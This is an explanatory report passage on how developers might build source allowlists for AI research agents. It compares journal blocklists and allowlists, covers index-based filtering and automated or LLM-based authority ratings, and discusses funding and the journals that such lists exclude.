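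The 61 journals on both a blocklist and an allowlist are a tiny share of the tens of thousands on the four lists. Strinzel and colleagues suggest that some of the 61 are legitimate journals blocklisted by mistake, some are poor journals that met an allowlist's easier criteria, and others are in between or have changed over time. The small overlap doesn't show that the lists are accurate, because it leaves out any bad journal that isn't on a blocklist yet.

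The team also sorted the lists' 198 criteria by how easily someone could check them:

| List | Easy to check from one source | Needs several sources | Needs a personal judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOAJ (allowlist) | 77% | 10% | 13% |
| Cabells' allowlist | 47% | 21% | 31% |
| Cabells' blocklist | 35% | 48% | 17% |
| Beall's list | 31% | 43% | 24% |

Judging a journal for a blocklist is slower than checking it against DOAJ's criteria, because the reviewer often has to show that a claim is false, for example by establishing that a listed editor never agreed to join the board. Many of DOAJ's criteria only require a journal to publish certain information about itself, which a poor journal can also do. More than half of the criteria about peer review, which a scientist would most want to know about, needed a personal judgement.

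Easy criteria can miss poor peer review. In 2013, according to Kakamad and colleagues, the journalist John Bohannon sent fake papers with serious errors to 304 open-access journals, and 157 accepted them. Some of the publishers were in DOAJ at the time. DOAJ introduced stricter criteria the following year, so its current journals might do better, but nobody seems to have repeated the test on them.

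Strinzel and colleagues grouped the criteria into seven topics. None of the topics was whether an article could help someone cause harm, so these lists are little help against dual-use content.

### A hundred domains and thousands of hosts

Several providers limit an allowlist to 100 domains, which is very few compared with the number of places that publish research. In 2018 the DOAJ index included 5,638 publishers, so 100 entries would have covered fewer than 2% of them even if each had only one domain. The index has nearly doubled since then. Frantsvåg counted 64,323 records in ROAD, a larger database of open-access publications that have an ISSN, and about 56,400 of those could be current journals. These figures leave out most subscription journals and the repositories where universities keep copies of their researchers' papers.

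Publishers vary so much in size that 100 well-chosen domains would cover far more than 2% of papers. In *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026) put 100 common health questions to ChatGPT and recorded 615 citations to 248 organisations. Ten organisations, led by Wikipedia, the Mayo Clinic and the Cleveland Clinic, supplied 325 of the citations and the other 238 supplied 290, which gives an idea of how quickly the returns from adding sources diminish.

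Those numbers are enough to work out how well a list of the 100 most cited organisations would have done. If any of the 148 organisations below the cut-off had two citations, the 90 between the top ten and the cut-off would each have had at least two as well. Together they would then have had at least

90 × 2 + 2 + 147 = 329

citations, but there were only 290. Each of the 148 therefore had exactly one, and the list would have covered

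(615 − 148) / 615 ≈ 76%

of the citations.

A real list would cover less, because its author would have to write it before seeing the questions. But some missing citations would be no loss, since about a quarter of all the citations went to commercial health sites and the websites of individual practices, many of which a developer might want to exclude. Consumer health also has a few famous institutions that answer most of the common questions, while research questions probably draw on a wider range of hosts.

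### Letting an index choose

A developer can add a single index, such as PubMed or OpenAlex, to the allowlist instead of listing thousands of publishers. The agent can then search papers from all those publishers, and the index's staff add new journals. This saves most of the work of finding candidate sources. Claude Science searches the literature this way.

The agent may still need other sites to read the papers in full. What counts as a source depends on the index. Using a selective index like DOAJ saves much of the work of judging journals but leaves out many of them. A very broad one like OpenAlex includes journals that no curated list has assessed, so finding a paper there doesn't mean anyone has approved the journal.

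A program could combine the two by searching OpenAlex and keeping only papers from journals in DOAJ. Filtering by journal is more precise than filtering by domain when one site hosts both good and bad journals. But this filter would exclude subscription journals and preprints, which DOAJ doesn't cover. The program should also match journals by ISSN, because many have similar names. When Florath checked the ISSNs, 19.6% of the references that the software had first labelled predatory had been labelled based on evidence about a different publication.

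Even this judges whole journals, while the agent reads single papers. Barnsby says that vetting articles instead of journals would "exponentially increase our workload".

### Automated ratings

Software can do some of the checking. *Aletheia-Probe* (Florath, 2026) describes the program used in the arXiv study. The program looks a journal up in several lists, then checks its publishing record for warning signs, such as very few citations per paper. It shows the result from each source and reports "UNKNOWN" when there is too little evidence.

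Florath warns that legitimate journals from Africa, Southeast Asia, Latin America and Eastern Europe will often come back as unknown, because the underlying lists mostly cover English-language journals from Western institutions. An allowlist built from these results would leave those journals out.

Machine learning can classify journals that no list covers, but with more mistakes. One model that Florath cites uses a journal's website and publication data, and has a false-positive rate of around 24%. Its developers say an expert still needs to review the journals it flags.

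A developer could also ask a language model which sites are trustworthy. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested how well five open models could rank web domains by authority. The true ranking came from PageRank, which gives a page a high score when other high-scoring pages link to it. Each model ranked sets of ten domains, one from each level of authority.

Given only the domain names, the best model produced rankings that had a correlation of about 0.75 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Adding text from the web pages mostly made the rankings worse, and in one setup an 8-billion-parameter model's correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.29. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that a source's authority is separate from how well its pages read, so the writing can mislead a model that uses it.

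A correlation of 0.75 would be useful for sorting a long list of candidates before a person reviews them. It is a less reliable basis for final decisions, because each set ranged from obscure sites to very prominent ones, and the sites a developer struggles to judge are likely to be much more alike. The five models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so a leading model might do better.

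The larger problem is that PageRank measures a site's prominence, regardless of its accuracy. A huge number of pages link to Reddit and Wikipedia, for example, even though outsiders can plant text there. A new journal or a small laboratory's website has few incoming links, however good its work is.

Prominence can still help with some questions. Yao and colleagues wrote 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, and collected ten pages for each from a mix of prominent and obscure sites. Models answered more accurately when they kept the pages they had rated most authoritative. Well-known institutions often answer questions of this kind.

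### Who pays and who is left out

DOAJ received just over €1.5 million in contributions in 2025, or about €66 per indexed journal. Libraries and other institutions gave 71%, publishers and aggregators 26%, and research funders 3%. A developer who uses DOAJ's free data to build an allowlist relies on work that university libraries mostly pay for. Ball lists growing bot traffic among the pressures on services like DOAJ, and DOAJ has started a paid data service so that commercial users contribute.

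A company can charge for its list instead, but then fewer people can use or check it. Strinzel and colleagues couldn't update their comparison in 2022 because the price of Cabells' data had risen tenfold. Publishing a blocklist is also legally risky, as Beall probably discovered. Keeping the list private reduces that risk, but then the owner of a blocked site can't find out about a mistake and appeal.

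Applying to an allowlist costs journals time and expertise, which some have much more of than others:

| Country | Share of rejected journals | Share of journals in DOAJ |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 27.2% | 11.6% |
| India | 10.1% | 1.8% |
| Türkiye | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Brazil | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Nigeria | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Spain | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| United Kingdom | 1.7% | 10.0% |

Some of these differences reflect journal quality. An earlier study that Frantsvåg cites found that 27% of predatory publishers were in India. But Frantsvåg thinks many of the rejected journals could deserve a place and lack only the knowledge, money or time to complete the application. The UK has several large commercial publishers whose staff know the application process well.

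Journals that publish mainly in Indonesian or Turkish make up a much larger share of DOAJ's rejections than of its index, but the opposite is true for Spanish, Portuguese and Polish, so language alone doesn't explain the pattern. Help for journals may matter more. DOAJ has volunteers in nearly 40 countries and accepts that a journal may need advice before it can pass. A software developer with a list of 100 domains probably has no one who can assess a journal in Indonesian.

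Adding a second index may not bring in the journals that the first one missed. *Discoverability of African Journals by Google Scholar and Inclusion in Scopus* found that only 9.3% of 418 open-access African journals were in DOAJ. Those journals were also much more likely than the others to be in Scopus, a large commercial index, so the two indexes tend to leave out the same journals.

Rules that seem reasonable for most journals can exclude new journals and those in small fields. DOAJ requires at least ten published research articles, which a new journal won't have at first. It also rejects journals in which members of the editorial board wrote more than a quarter of the articles. This limit is a sensible guard against editors who publish their own work without proper review, but it is harder to meet in a field so small that most of its experts are on the board.

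DOAJ stopped accepting journals that publish only special issues because it was worried about poor-quality ones. It dropped the restriction after objections from several humanities and social science journals that had worked that way for years. They could object because DOAJ publishes its criteria and tells applicants why it has rejected them, whereas a journal missing from a research agent's allowlist would probably never know.
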